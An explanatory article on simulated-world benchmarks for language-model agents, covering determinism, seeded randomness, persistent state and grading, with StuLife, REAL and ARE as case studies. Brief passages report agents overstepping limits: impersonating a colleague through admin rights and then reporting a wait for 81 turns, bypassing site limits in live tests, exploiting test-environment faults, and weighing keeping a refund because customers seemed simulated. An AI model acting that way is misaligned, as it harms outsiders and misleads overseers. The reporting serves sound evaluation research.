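# Simulated-world benchmarks for language-model agents: determinism, persistent state, and keeping the world apart from the grading

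## What a simulated-world benchmark consists of

A simulated-world benchmark tests an AI agent inside software that stands in for a real setting, such as a company, an online shop or a university campus. The agent is a large language model with access to tools. The model writes a request, for instance to read a calendar or pay a supplier, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next request. Researchers use these tests to compare models and to see how agents fail before giving them access to real accounts and money. Some tests end after five or ten requests, while others run for thousands, over a simulated year or more. In the longer tests, the results depend heavily on how the simulation is built. The builders have to decide whether the same actions always have the same effects, what the world keeps from one step or task to the next, and whether the code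 that runs the world is separate from the code that scores the agent.

### One trial, from start to score

In an invented example, an agent has a small task to do in a simulated calendar. The calendar is a database table that holds three one-hour events before the agent acts.

| ID | Event | Start | Attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Budget review | Tuesday 10:00 | Ana, Ben |
| 18 | Dentist | Wednesday 14:00 | Ana |
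| 19 | Site visit | Thursday 09:00 | Ben |

This is the starting state. A separate program, the task controller, instructs the agent to move the budget review to Wednesday, in the first full hour from 14:00 onward when both attendees are free. It also gives the agent a list of tools, some for reading the table and others for creating, changing or deleting events.

The agent asks for Tuesday's events and gets back event 17. It asks for Wednesday's and gets back event 18, which rules out 14:00. These replies are observations, and neither request changes the table. The agent then calls the tool that changes events, giving it the ID 17 and the new start, Wednesday 15:00. The calendar's code checks that event 17 exists, overwrites one field in one row and returns "updated". The agent tells the user that the meeting has moved, and the trial (one attempt by one agent at one task) ends.

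The table's contents at that moment are the final state. A grader, in this case a few lines of code, compares them with the ground truth, which is the stored final state that the task requires. Here, event 17 must be on Wednesday at 15:00 and the other two rows must be unchanged. The two states match, so the trial scores 1. If the agent had instead created a new event on Wednesday and left the old one on Tuesday, the score would be 0, even if its closing message had been the same word for word. The score would also be 0 if the agent had moved the meeting correctly but deleted Ben's site visit. That deletion would be a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require.

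Published tasks are longer but have the same parts. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) has 224 tasks set in replicas of Google Calendar and three other office services. One task, which takes at least seven calls, requires the agent to set up a calendar for a stargazing group, give a co-organiser write access, add a watch party for a meteor shower, find an hour on Saturday evening when a third person is free, and delete a cancelled event from another calendar.

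### The formal model

Papers on these benchmarks usually describe the agent and its world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information that goes back to 1965. Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, write it out in full for StuLife, their simulated university campus. In terms of the calendar, its main parts are these:

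- a set of states: every possible content of the table;
- a set of actions: every tool call the agent could make, with every possible argument;
- a transition function T(s' | s, a): the probability that the world passes into state s' when the agent takes action a in state s;
- observations: what the agent gets to see after each action, which is normally only a part of the state;
- a reward: a number that measures how well the agent did.

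"Markov" means that the next state can depend only on the current state and the current action. If an event from last week can still affect next week, the state must therefore contain some trace of it. For example, a simulated shop where goods arrive ten days after the order must store the pending delivery, even if no tool lets the agent see it. The state includes everything the world stores at one moment that can affect what happens next, such as clocks and queues as well as visible records.

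A deterministic world is the special case in which, for each state s and action a, exactly one next state s' has T(s' | s, a) = 1. The observation must be fully determined too. T can then be written as an ordinary function, s' = T(s, a). *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated startup that an agent runs for a year. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the function is Python code that takes the database of a simulated shop or airline and a tool call, and returns the changed database and a reply. But the customer in τ-bench is a second language model whose words vary from trial to trial, so the conversation is not deterministic even though the database is. For any benchmark described as deterministic, one has to check which parts the word covers.

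Determinism does not make a world predictable for the agent, because the agent sees so little of it. In the calendar trial, the agent never looked at Thursday. In YC-Bench, roughly a third of the clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the simulation increases the amount of work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. No tool identifies these clients, so the agent has to infer which they are from its own failures. Observations can even omit the effects of the agent's own actions. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) models an enterprise database in which a tool response may omit changes that an action caused in other records. This would be like moving the budget review without being told that the move also released its meeting room.

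Bonet (2009) points out in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* that if actions and observations are both deterministic, the agent's only source of uncertainty is the starting state. An agent that knew the starting state and the rules could work out every later state. One of his examples is the game Mastermind, where the secret word never changes and a fixed rule determines the answer to each guess, so the player is uncertain only about the word.

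The reward can come at the end or along the way. In *ProgAgent* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, a program checks the result once, when the trial ends, and returns 0 or 1. YC-Bench defines the reward at each step as the net change in the company's funds. Write f₀ for the starting funds, $200,000, and f₁, f₂ and so on for the funds after each step. The rewards then add up to

(f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (fₙ − fₙ₋₁) = fₙ − f₀,

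because all the middle terms cancel. A reward that looks like a running commentary on the agent's decisions comes to the same thing as reading the bank balance in the final state.

### What the agent reports and what the world holds

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms that fit most of these benchmarks. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. Evaluators need to run several trials of each task, even in a deterministic world, because a model's outputs vary between attempts. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including the model's messages, reasoning and tool calls, and the responses to those calls. The outcome is the final state of the world.

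The guide illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A language model can write that sentence whether or not the booking went through, so a grader that reads only the closing message cannot tell the two cases apart. The complete transcript would help, since it also contains the tool calls and their responses, but those responses may not include everything that happened, as the adversarial clients and the silently released meeting room show.

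Anthropic defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. It may be code, another model or a person, and one task can have several graders, each with several checks. The term "harness" is confusing because people use it for two programs. An evaluation harness hands out tasks and tools, records the steps, grades the results and adds up the scores. The task controller in the calendar example is an evaluation harness. An agent harness turns the model into an agent by feeding it text, passing on its tool calls and selecting what the model still sees when the conversation grows too long. A score therefore measures the model and its agent harness together. In YC-Bench, for instance, the model sees only the last 20 turns of its conversation and a page of notes that it can write for itself. He et al. found that using these notes was the strongest predictor of success.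 A different rule about what to cut might well have produced a different ranking.

### What makes a task long-horizon

Builders call many of these benchmarks "long-horizon", which most simply means that a trial takes many steps. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1,000 to 4,000 steps for a trial of its own benchmark, in which an agent runs up to four online stores. In *CEO Arena* (2026), where agents run competing companies for 500 simulated days, the logs of 424 company trials contain 799,569 tool calls, an average of nearly 1,900 per trial, compared with three in the shortest trial of the calendar example.

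Such counts are rough. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of the testing company Andon Labs, put the company's Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the τ-bench family at about 10, but cautioned that he had not surveyed the whole field. Fan and colleagues put Vending-Bench 2 at 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The gap may be partly due to the different units, since a model can make several tool calls in one turn. The number of turns also depends on the agent. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the year in 432 turns, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628.

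The benchmarks also differ greatly in how much time they simulate. *MiniCorp* (2026) lists business simulations that last a month, a year and, for one abstract financial model, 132 months. But simulations of the same length can be different tests, because a month can pass without any work if the agent can jump the clock forward. In YC-Bench, time passes only when the agent issues a command to advance it. In E-Commerce Bench, every tool except the jump to the next day uses simulated time, so looking things up takes hours from the same working day as acting. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes and opening a store takes 60, out of a 600-minute day.

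Dependence between steps is the better criterion for calling a task long-horizon. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any task whose result depends on what carries over between interactions: information the agent has to keep, earlier steps that later ones build on, and mistakes it has to recover from. A thousand separate calendar tasks, each with a fresh calendar, don't make a long-horizon test under that definition. YC-Bench qualifies because each completed contract builds trust with a client, and trust cuts the work in later contracts by up to half. The successful models had pulled ahead of the others about 60 days into the simulated year.

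Wang and colleagues also show that the raw number of actions can be misleading. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It used its administrator rights to rename its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The trial took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and those two actions determined the result. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the required horizon, which is the number of actions a task needs, from the realized horizon, which is the number the agent takes. Repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Agent-Diff reports the required horizon, measured as the smallest number of calls that would complete the task. Its tasks need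 5.3 calls on average and 24 at most, so they are short even if a struggling agent takes many more.

### Why builders simulate at all

An agent could do all of this on real services, and some evaluators have tried it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes test settings that range from controlled simulations to the open web. One problem with live services is that they change, which Pysklo and colleagues call "temporal instability". A question about today's flight prices has a different right answer tomorrow, so evaluators must fetch the ground truth again for each test, and two agents tested a week apart take different tests.

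Andon Labs met a costlier form of the problem when it let Gemini 3.1 Pro run a real café in Stockholm. The café lost about $6,000 in a few months, before fixed costs, and the figures improved a little after the company replaced the model with GPT-5.5. Petersson did not present this as proof that GPT-5.5 was the better manager. Gemini had run the café during its opening, with newspaper coverage and unusual demand, and GPT-5.5 inherited a quieter business. Nobody can go back to March and reopen the café with GPT-5.5, but a simulation can start each model from the same conditions. Andon Labs used one after Gemini, working as the DJ of the company's radio station, played a marching song of the Nazi-era army at a listener's request. The company recreated the situation in software and ran it in 25 trials. Grok 4.3 played the song more than nine times in ten and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time,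 while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time.

Live tests can also hurt people who never agreed to take part. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A simulation protects outsiders only while it stays isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of records from recent internal evaluations found several faults in how the isolated test environments were set up. Models had used these faults but had not compromised any outside system.

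Simulated worlds have these advantages but are less realistic. A simulated service may behave differently from the original, so Pysklo and colleagues test their replica against the real service, requiring the same replies only for the requests that the tasks call for. This does not prevent an agent from working out that it is in a simulation. In one simulated business, Claude Fable 5 considered keeping a customer's refund, reasoning that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Petersson has responded by building simulations from the records of real businesses, hoping that agents will find them harder to recognise.

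## The three principles in one benchmark: the StuLife campus

StuLife combines all three design choices, and its builders wrote them down as principles. The agent plays a computer science student through a term of classes, room bookings, club duties and exams. In an appendix on the architecture, Cai and colleagues, who released the benchmark in August 2025, commit themselves to the following:

- Persistent state: one campus exists for the whole evaluation, so a course registered in the first week is still on the timetable in every later task.
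- Determinism: every component follows fixed rules, without randomness, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same states and outcomes.
- Separation: the environment only simulates the campus, while the task controller handles the instructions and grades the final state against the ground truth.

*Building a Self-Evolving Agent via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, the guide that the research group ECNU-ICALK published with its code, describes the two sides as separate Python classes. `CampusEnvironment` is a single long-running object that holds the state of the campus, offers the agent its tools, and contains "no task-specific logic". `CampusTask` loads each task, gives the agent the time and the rules, and runs the agent's actions against those tools.

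The benchmark has 1,284 tasks, of which 486 take place in class, 638 involve daily campus life (finding buildings, registering for courses, contacting advisors, using the library, joining clubs) and 160 are exam questions. The builders used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to write the handbooks, course catalogues and instructions, and ordinary scripts to compute routes and dependencies. They drew the exam material at random from a larger pool. None of this conflicts with determinism, because it all happened before the first trial and every agent gets the same finished tasks.

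### Registering for courses

Course registration shows the principles at their clearest. Each course has a popularity between 0 and 100, and the agent secures places with priority passes. An S-Pass works at any popularity, an A-Pass below 95 and a B-Pass below 85. B-Passes are unlimited, but in the first semester the agent gets only two A-Passes for required courses. Suppose it also has one S-Pass and wants these four required courses (the courses and their popularity are invented):

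| Course | Popularity | Weakest pass that secures a place |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning | 96 | S-Pass |
| Algorithms | 91 | A-Pass |
| Linear Algebra | 88 | A-Pass |
| Databases | 84 | B-Pass |

Only one assignment of passes secures all four courses. If the agent spends an A-Pass on Databases, it has to use a B-Pass for Algorithms or Linear Algebra, and that registration fails. StuLife compares a course's popularity, such as 91, with a threshold instead of holding a lottery for crowded courses, as a real university might, so the same draft always gets the same result.

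The agent drafts the timetable, which it can change as often as it likes, and then submits it in one step. The registered courses and any remaining passes carry over into the second semester's planning, which has new rules: seven courses instead of eight, and one A-Pass for required courses instead of two. An agent that repeats its first-semester routine will run out of passes.

To get a single solution, the builders started with the timetable the agent should end up with and chose popularity figures to fit it, using 95 or more where they wanted an S-Pass and 85 to 94 where they wanted an A-Pass. The correct answer therefore shaped the world's data, but the world's code does not need to read it while the agent is acting.

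The agent also gets a good deal of help from a roommate or an academic counsellor, who sends it a message about changes in popularity between tasks. The template for these messages, which Cai and colleagues print in full, requires each message to justify every course the agent should add or drop and every pass it should change. The suggestions are worded tentatively, for example by saying that the S-Pass might be safer on a course and asking what the agent thinks. An agent can probably succeed at many of these tasks by turning the suggestions into tool calls, without working out the best use of its passes.

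### The calendar, the location tracker and the email log

The agent cannot read or advance the clock. The task controller gives it the time, such as 8:00 on a certain day, and the agent has to work out whether it should be somewhere. It has a calendar for this, in which it can create, change and delete entries. It can also add entries to a club's calendar and see when an advisor is free or busy.

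To move around, the agent computes a route with a campus map tool and passes it to a second tool, which changes the agent's location. The builders generated the correct routes with the same shortest-path algorithm that the map tool runs, so an agent that enters the right stops and constraints gets the correct route. Although the world is described as persistent, the agent's location carries over between tasks only within a day, and it resets to a default place, such as the dormitory, at the start of the next.

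The email system is an append-only log. It doesn't deliver messages, and the agent has no tool for deleting them. At the end of a task, the final state therefore includes every email the agent sent, even the mistaken ones. The tracker holds only the agent's last location, and a calendar entry can disappear without a trace.

### A persistent world and an agent without memory

In the default protocol, the state of the campus carries over from one task to the next, but each task begins with an empty conversation history. The agent must use a tool to save any information it will need in a later task, usually as a calendar entry, and must then think to look there.

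One published case study shows how this goes wrong. On a Wednesday afternoon, the agent learned that it had to complete a "Campus Challenge" at 8:15 the next morning by passing five points on the campus. It created a calendar entry with the right title and time but left the description empty. On Thursday it received only the current time. It opened its calendar, which most agents did not do, but found no list of points because the world had stored exactly what the agent had entered. A human participant given the same instructions typed all five points into the description.

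Such gaps can affect later tasks. In the first task, one agent read that two introductory courses met every day of the opening week, and that one of them also met daily in week 19. It added only the Monday sessions to its calendar and declared the task finished. In later tasks, it would have no calendar reminder to attend the other sessions.

StuLife's builders invented arbitrary rules so that models couldn't answer from general knowledge. A lecturer teaches the rules in one class and tests them in another. When one agent had to apply the "Boolean Alchemy Spectral Protocol" to a logical expression, it remarked that this was not a standard term, used ordinary logic and got the wrong answer. Cai and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, a term that normally describes a neural network losing old skills when it trains on new ones. In this case, the earlier lecture was missing from the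 agent's input. The failure shows that neither the agent nor its harness had saved the rule, but it reveals little about what the model could have remembered if it had been allowed to.

### The scores from 2025

The main score, StuGPA, runs from 0 to 100. Exam accuracy accounts for up to 50 points, class attendance for up to 30, and campus life for up to 20. The campus life portion includes a responsibility score, which falls when the agent books a library seat and doesn't use it or misses a meeting it arranged. In the default protocol, GPT-5 came first with 17.90, just ahead of Grok 4 with 17.38. The human baseline, set by students, was 85.24. Grok 4 completed more tasks, however, with 15.23% against GPT-5's 12.35%.

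GPT-5 answered 27 of the 160 exam questions correctly (16.88%). Each question has four options, so guessing on all of them would yield about 40 correct answers. Missed midterms probably explain the low score. Midterms make up half of the questions, and the agent can take them only by going to the right classroom at the right time. An agent that missed every midterm and guessed on the online finals would average 20 correct answers. Exam accuracy contributed about 8.4 of GPT-5's 17.9 points, so nearly half of the best score on the benchmark may reflect little more than guessing and whether the agent attended the midterms.

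To check whether the questions were answerable, the builders ran a second test that gave each model the relevant lecture notes or handbook passages. GPT-5 then answered 98.5% of the in-class questions and 97.5% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 88.6% and 82.5% for humans, which is good evidence that the questions are answerable. Cai and colleagues conclude that StuLife is difficult because models must find, keep and retrieve the right information over time. That is plausible, but the second test also removed the need to attend class, so it can't show whether a model failed to retain the lecture's content or never attended the lecture.

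The comparison with humans also needs caution, because some of the 67-point gap comes from the test conditions. The default protocol wiped the models' history between tasks, while human participants kept their memories. In another case study, a human participant spots an odd rule at the end of a long handout, guesses that it will be in the quiz, and remembers it.

Adding MemGPT, a memory system that organises stored information for a model, modestly raised the score of the open model Qwen3-235B, from a default of 16.03 to 19.99. With further advice on planning and study skills, the model reached 21.07, higher than GPT-5 without a memory. A cruder method, which searched past transcripts for similar passages and pasted them into the prompt, lowered the score from the default to 10.98. Newer models have long since replaced those tested, and as of March 2026 the leaderboard that Cai and colleagues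 maintain had no later entries, so the published scores do not show how current agents would do.

GPT-5's success rates in the three groups would also average 12.08% if all 1,284 tasks counted, but the published total is 12.35%. The figures do fit 116 successes in 939 tasks: 26 of 334 in-class tasks, 63 of 445 daily tasks and 27 of 160 exam questions. The rates for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 fit the same 939 tasks. Cai and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 345. The ranking may well be unaffected, but anyone who reruns the benchmark needs to know which tasks to count.

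### Where the implementation strains the principles

Room booking causes the most trouble because it conflicts with two of the principles and perhaps all three. When the agent asks which rooms or seats are free, the system's answer depends on whether the question is relevant to the current task.

If it does not, availability is "generated randomly", subject to existing bookings. This contradicts the statement that the simulation excludes randomness. A fixed seed could make the random lists repeatable, but neither the paper nor the code's guide mentions one for this purpose. Without a seed, two agents that take identical actions may see different rooms and, if they book one, end up in different states, despite the guarantee that identical actions have identical outcomes. The effect on scores is probably small, because these queries are by definition irrelevant to the task.

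If the question does matter, the system builds the list around the stored correct answer. For example, if the agent needs a quiet seat with a power outlet for four hours, the system offers several seats, perhaps including a quiet one without power and a powered one in the discussion area, and makes sure that only the correct seat meets every requirement. Unlike the popularity figures for courses, the list is created while the agent is acting. The code that answers the query must therefore have access to the task's requirements and solution, which is hard to reconcile with an environment that has no task-specific logic.

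In the formal model's terms, the same campus records and query can produce different observations depending on which task is active. The builders could restore determinism by counting the task and its answer as part of the state, but the world would then contain information that, under the third principle, belongs in the task controller.

Cai and colleagues chose this design because every reservation task must have a solution. That is difficult to guarantee in a persistent world, since over hundreds of tasks an agent may book a room that a later task requires, whether by mistake or for good reason. ECNU-ICALK says that a booked room stays booked for all later tasks. It is unclear what happens when the required room is already taken, because the paper mentions existing bookings only in connection with the random lists. Either the task becomes impossible, so not every task has a solution, or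 the old booking is overridden, so the world is not fully persistent.

Persistence is also weaker than it looks for advisors and clubs. The agent applies to an advisor by email, but the email log produces no replies. In one published log, the agent learns that an advisor has rejected the student from the instructions for the next task, and the builders had fixed some rejections in advance. The agent's own mistakes persist through the scoring. If the agent fails the task of joining a club, every later task for that club counts as failed, however well the agent carries it out, so one error can lower the score many times. The task controller imposes this lasting consequence, which doesn't result from anything that happens on the campus.

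This rule is especially harsh when combined with how emails are graded. The recipient, subject and body must match the ground truth word for word, so a harmless change to a club application could make the agent fail the whole series of tasks. Strict matching has some justification, because the instructions supply the exact text to send. One agent made a formatting error on its first attempt and then sent a version with several sentences missing, which was a real failure to follow instructions. But the check would also fail an email that was missing a single comma.

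Some of the grading also relies on more than a comparison of final states. In-class tasks and exams make up half of the benchmark, and the agent must answer them with a letter from A to D in its reply, without using a tool. For complex tasks, ECNU-ICALK also checks the order of actions, such as whether the agent looked up a room's availability before booking it.

StuLife deliberately departs from persistence at one point. An agent's earlier choices matter until the end of the two-semester registration sequence, when the student joins an "Excellent Student Program" and the story gives every agent that has done its work correctly the same timetable. The builders call this a convergence point and use it to make scores on later tasks comparable.

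Cai and colleagues plan to loosen the principles further in later versions. They want to add course prerequisites, which an agent must pass in sequence, and rules that change while the simulation is running. Both are compatible with a deterministic world if the changes follow a fixed script. But they also plan to add "stochastic outcomes", open-ended problems and more hidden information, to discourage shortcuts and "leaderboard hacking". They originally excluded randomness to make the benchmark repeatable. Adding random outcomes would make it harder to succeed with a memorised sequence of actions, but would sacrifice that repeatability.

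## What determinism means and how it is built

StuLife's design ruled out randomness, but its room lists still ended up random. Part of the difficulty is that people use "deterministic" for at least four different claims about a benchmark.

### Four claims behind one word

- Fixed start: every trial of a task begins in the same state.
- Chance-free rules: the code that computes the next state makes no random draws.
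- Seeded chance: the code does make random draws, but a seed fixes them. A seed is a number from which a pseudo-random generator computes its whole sequence, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.
- Repeatable trial: running the trial again produces the same transcript, including everything the agent writes.

A simulated world can start the same way every time and still have rules that depend on chance. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated companies, generates each company from a specification and a seed before the agent starts. The same specification and seed always give the same company and the same correct answer, while changing the seed from 42 to 43 gives a different company. A fixed start like this leaves open how later events are decided. A simulated shop, for example, could begin every trial with the same $500 and 40 mugs but decide each day's sales with unseeded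 randomness, so two trials would diverge on the first day.

Rules that involve no chance don't need a random seed. StuLife's course registration, for example, uses fixed thresholds and makes no random draws. The starting state can still be random under such rules, as in the card game patience, where the only randomness is in the shuffle.

Seeding a world's random events usually doesn't make a trial repeatable, because the model's outputs still vary. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, records a "fingerprint" of the tools, the schedule of changes and the seed at the start of each run, and compares only runs with the same fingerprint. A rerun reproduces the world but not the scores, because the servers that run the model still sample its words at random. Less is repeatable when the world contains several models. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) has language models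 trade in a simulated market, where the seed fixes the starting conditions and the order in which the traders act. The traders' decisions still vary, so two runs with the same seed can have different market histories before the event under study happens.

Experimenters can vary the two kinds of chance separately. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran each agent 32 times per setting, combining eight seeds for the game with four for the model's sampling. Researchers can use this design to estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from the game and how much from the agent.

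In the formal model, a world with chance computes its next state as s' = T(s, a, u), where u is a random draw. A pseudo-random generator computes each draw from its own internal state. If s includes that internal state, the draw is no longer a separate input, and the rule is again an ordinary function s' = T(s, a). A seeded world is therefore deterministic in the strict sense. But two trials are guaranteed to match only if their actions are the same, and two different agents almost never take the same actions. Whether they still face the same chance events depends on how the program allocates its random numbers.

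### One extra lookup

Suppose a simulated shop makes $5 profit on each mug and $30 on each lamp, and always has enough stock. Every morning the program takes two numbers from a single seeded stream, one for the day's demand for mugs and one for lamps. The stream begins 6, 2, 9, 4, 7, 1, 5. The shop also has a tool for asking the supplier how many days a delivery would take, and the program takes that answer from the same stream.

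Agents A and B run the shop exactly the same way for three days, except that B asks for a delivery estimate on the first evening and then orders nothing.

| | Agent A | Agent B, single stream | Agent B, keyed draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: mugs, lamps | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Delivery estimate | not requested | 9 days | 3 days |
| Day 2: mugs, lamps | 9, 4 | 4, 7 | 9, 4 |
| Day 3: mugs, lamps | 7, 1 | 1, 5 | 7, 1 |
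| Total profit | $320 | $475 | $320 |

With the single stream, B's question uses up the 9 that would have been the next day's demand for mugs, and every later number moves up one place. B sells 14 lamps while A sells seven, and earns $155 more, only because it asked a question whose answer it ignored. The world is still deterministic, since rerunning B's actions with the same seed gives $475 every time.

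*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes the same flaw in epidemic models, most of which use one central random number generator. If one of two simulations being compared draws a random number that the other does not, all later draws can end up serving different purposes in the two simulations. A vaccine that can only help may then appear to increase disease.

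The remedy is to compute each number from a key that identifies what the number is for. In the shop, the demand for mugs on day 2 becomes h(seed, day 2, mugs), where h is a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a number that looks random. If the result is 9, it will be 9 every time the program computes it, whatever the agent has done in the meantime. The delivery estimate has its own key, so requesting it does not change demand. B therefore earns the same $320 as A, as the last column of the table shows.

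*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated stock market built this way. Each random draw has a key made up of a category, the time step, the participant and a draw number, and the program hashes this key with a secret derived from the seed. An agent chooses between two ways of softening a crash, and the simulator then runs both on the same market with identical random inputs. Any difference between the outcomes is therefore due to the intervention and its effects.

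Without the draw number in the key, an agent that asked for a second delivery estimate on the same day would get the first one again. The names in the key also have to stay the same across trials. If the shop numbers new products in the order the agent adds them, a vase may be product 3 in one trial and product 4 in another, and so have different demand in each. Klein and colleagues had this problem with births, since two versions of an epidemic may have different numbers of them. They use a draw linked to a parent to assign each newborn its place in the list of random numbers. With a running count, one extra birth would have shifted the place of everybody born later.

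*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a simulated startup that an agent runs for 500 days, uses an intermediate approach and gives each component of the simulator its own random-number generator. With the same seed, repeated market research uncovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever the agent does in the rest of the business. In the shop example, separate generators would have kept the delivery question from changing demand. Lamp demand could still change if lamps and mugs shared one demand generator. If the agent stopped selling mugs on day 2 and the program skipped their draw, lamps would get the 9 instead of the 4.

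Fixing the draws does not fix the sales. A draw might stand for the number of people who enter the shop, while the price determines how many of them buy. Two agents with different prices then sell different amounts to the same visitors, which is the difference the test should measure. The statistical gain follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. If X and Y are the two agents' profits under the same seed, then

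var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y).

Using the same random draws for X and Y makes them rise and fall together, which increases their covariance and makes the difference between them less noisy. In some of their applications, Klein and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many simulations for the same precision.

### Variation from ordinary code

Random draws are fairly easy to find because a programmer has to write them into the code. Other variation comes from code that makes no random draws.

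System clocks are one source of nondeterminism. If the calendar in the earlier example reads the computer's clock, a request for upcoming events returns all three events in a trial run on the Monday and none in a trial run on the Friday. A simulated clock fixes this by keeping the time in the world's state, where only the simulation can change it. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) extends the rule to the agents' own code, which should get the time and any random numbers from the simulator, without reading the system clock or calling a sleep function.

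Programs often label new records with a random string or the current time. The agent reads these identifiers in tool responses, and a small change in input can change a model's decision. A grader that compares whole records would also flag differences that don't matter. A simple counter removes the randomness but brings back the numbering problem from the vase example. Computing the identifier from a key avoids both problems.

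A database query that does not specify an order may return its rows in any order, and the order can change after an unrelated update. An agent that has to book a free room may well take the first one on the list. Sorting the rows by a fixed field, with the identifier to break ties, makes the order repeatable.

Parallel processes can break determinism because the result can depend on which finishes first. If a customer's payment and a supplier's bill reach an almost empty account at the same moment, their order determines whether the bill can be paid. The program can queue such events by simulated time, with a rule for ties. Lu and colleagues fix the order of operations within every step of their market, from the market maker's new prices through forced sales to the ordinary traders' orders. When processes must run in parallel for speed, each needs its own source of random numbers. *Evidence-to-Decision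 (E2D)* (2026), a method for planning cancer drug trials, assigns random streams to scenarios and repetitions independently of how the work is divided among computers, so adding machines does not change the random numbers drawn.

Determinism also depends on software versions. A library update can make the same seed produce different numbers, and a browser update can move a button. Builders therefore distribute a world in a container, which packages a program with the exact versions of the libraries it needs, or as a snapshot, a saved copy of an entire machine. Neither method prevents changes in outside services that the program calls while it runs.

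Builders can check for determinism by running the same list of actions twice and comparing the complete state after every step. The first mismatch shows where variation entered. CrashGym has much of what this test needs, since it logs every event on its exchange, keeps a running hash of the log, and can rebuild the full state from the log alone. The test has to cover different dates and machines, because two runs on one computer within the same minute would miss faults such as a stray read of the system clock or an unfixed library version.

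### Frozen copies of websites

Live websites have most of these problems, and the builder controls none of them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in their checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the environment should be "fully reproducible and frozen at the time of benchmark release". They advise against relying on external websites that keep changing, and ask builders to state the versions of the tools an agent will use.

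Their evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, in many cases because the grader looked for page elements under names that no longer existed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score in the section by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the estimate implies that the agent would have passed every broken task, so it is better read as an upper limit, though even half that loss would be enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard.

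*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, replaces the live web with copies of 11 well-known sites, including Staynb for Airbnb, Omnizon for Amazon, GoMail for Gmail and UDriver for Uber. Prices, availability and messages change only when the agent changes them, and dates and time zones are fixed. The agent is already logged in and faces no bot checks. In the paper's formal description, the transition function is deterministic.

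Before a trial, the test program opens a configuration page on the site, with the settings for that trial in the web address. The site then saves everything the agent changes, such as a booking or a message to a landlord, in the browser's local storage, so the changes survive a page refresh or a switch to another tab. Another page shows, at any time, how the current state differs from the initial one. People with three minutes per task and no prior information about the sites completed 96% of the benchmark's 112 tasks. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 41%, the highest score among models run with the builders' own basic agent.

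REAL also shows that a deterministic world can include failures. A tester can set UDriver to fail when it looks for a driver, to respond slowly, or to charge different prices. Every agent tested with that setting encounters the same failure, whereas in the real app only some agents would. Researchers can therefore study how agents recover without waiting for failures to happen by chance.

REAL's determinism still has two weaknesses. First, its builders host the sites, which saves testers from installing them, but the copies stay frozen only as long as the hosts don't change them. Second, REAL locks the date that the sites display, but a browser also runs timers. If UDriver's simulated search for a driver takes a few seconds of real time, an agent that looks after one second sees a different page from one that looks after five, even if both made the same clicks.

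### Worlds that move while the agent thinks

Some builders want time to pass while the agent is thinking, because it does in real life. *ARE* (2025), published in September, presents Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform that supports such worlds. Gaia2, the benchmark Meta built on it, has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with apps for email, chat, shopping, cabs and so on. In one scenario, the agent must message the colleagues it is due to meet to ask who will order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent should order one itself, and the grader accepts the order only within a certain margin of the right moment.

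ARE treats everything that happens as an event, including the agent's tool calls and incoming emails. It queues events in order of simulated time. Some have a set time, and others depend on earlier events or on a condition. For example, a ride is cancelled only if the agent has booked one. When the agent calls a wait tool, the clock jumps from event to event, so a scenario that spans hours can finish in minutes. In τ-bench, the database does not change until the agent acts.

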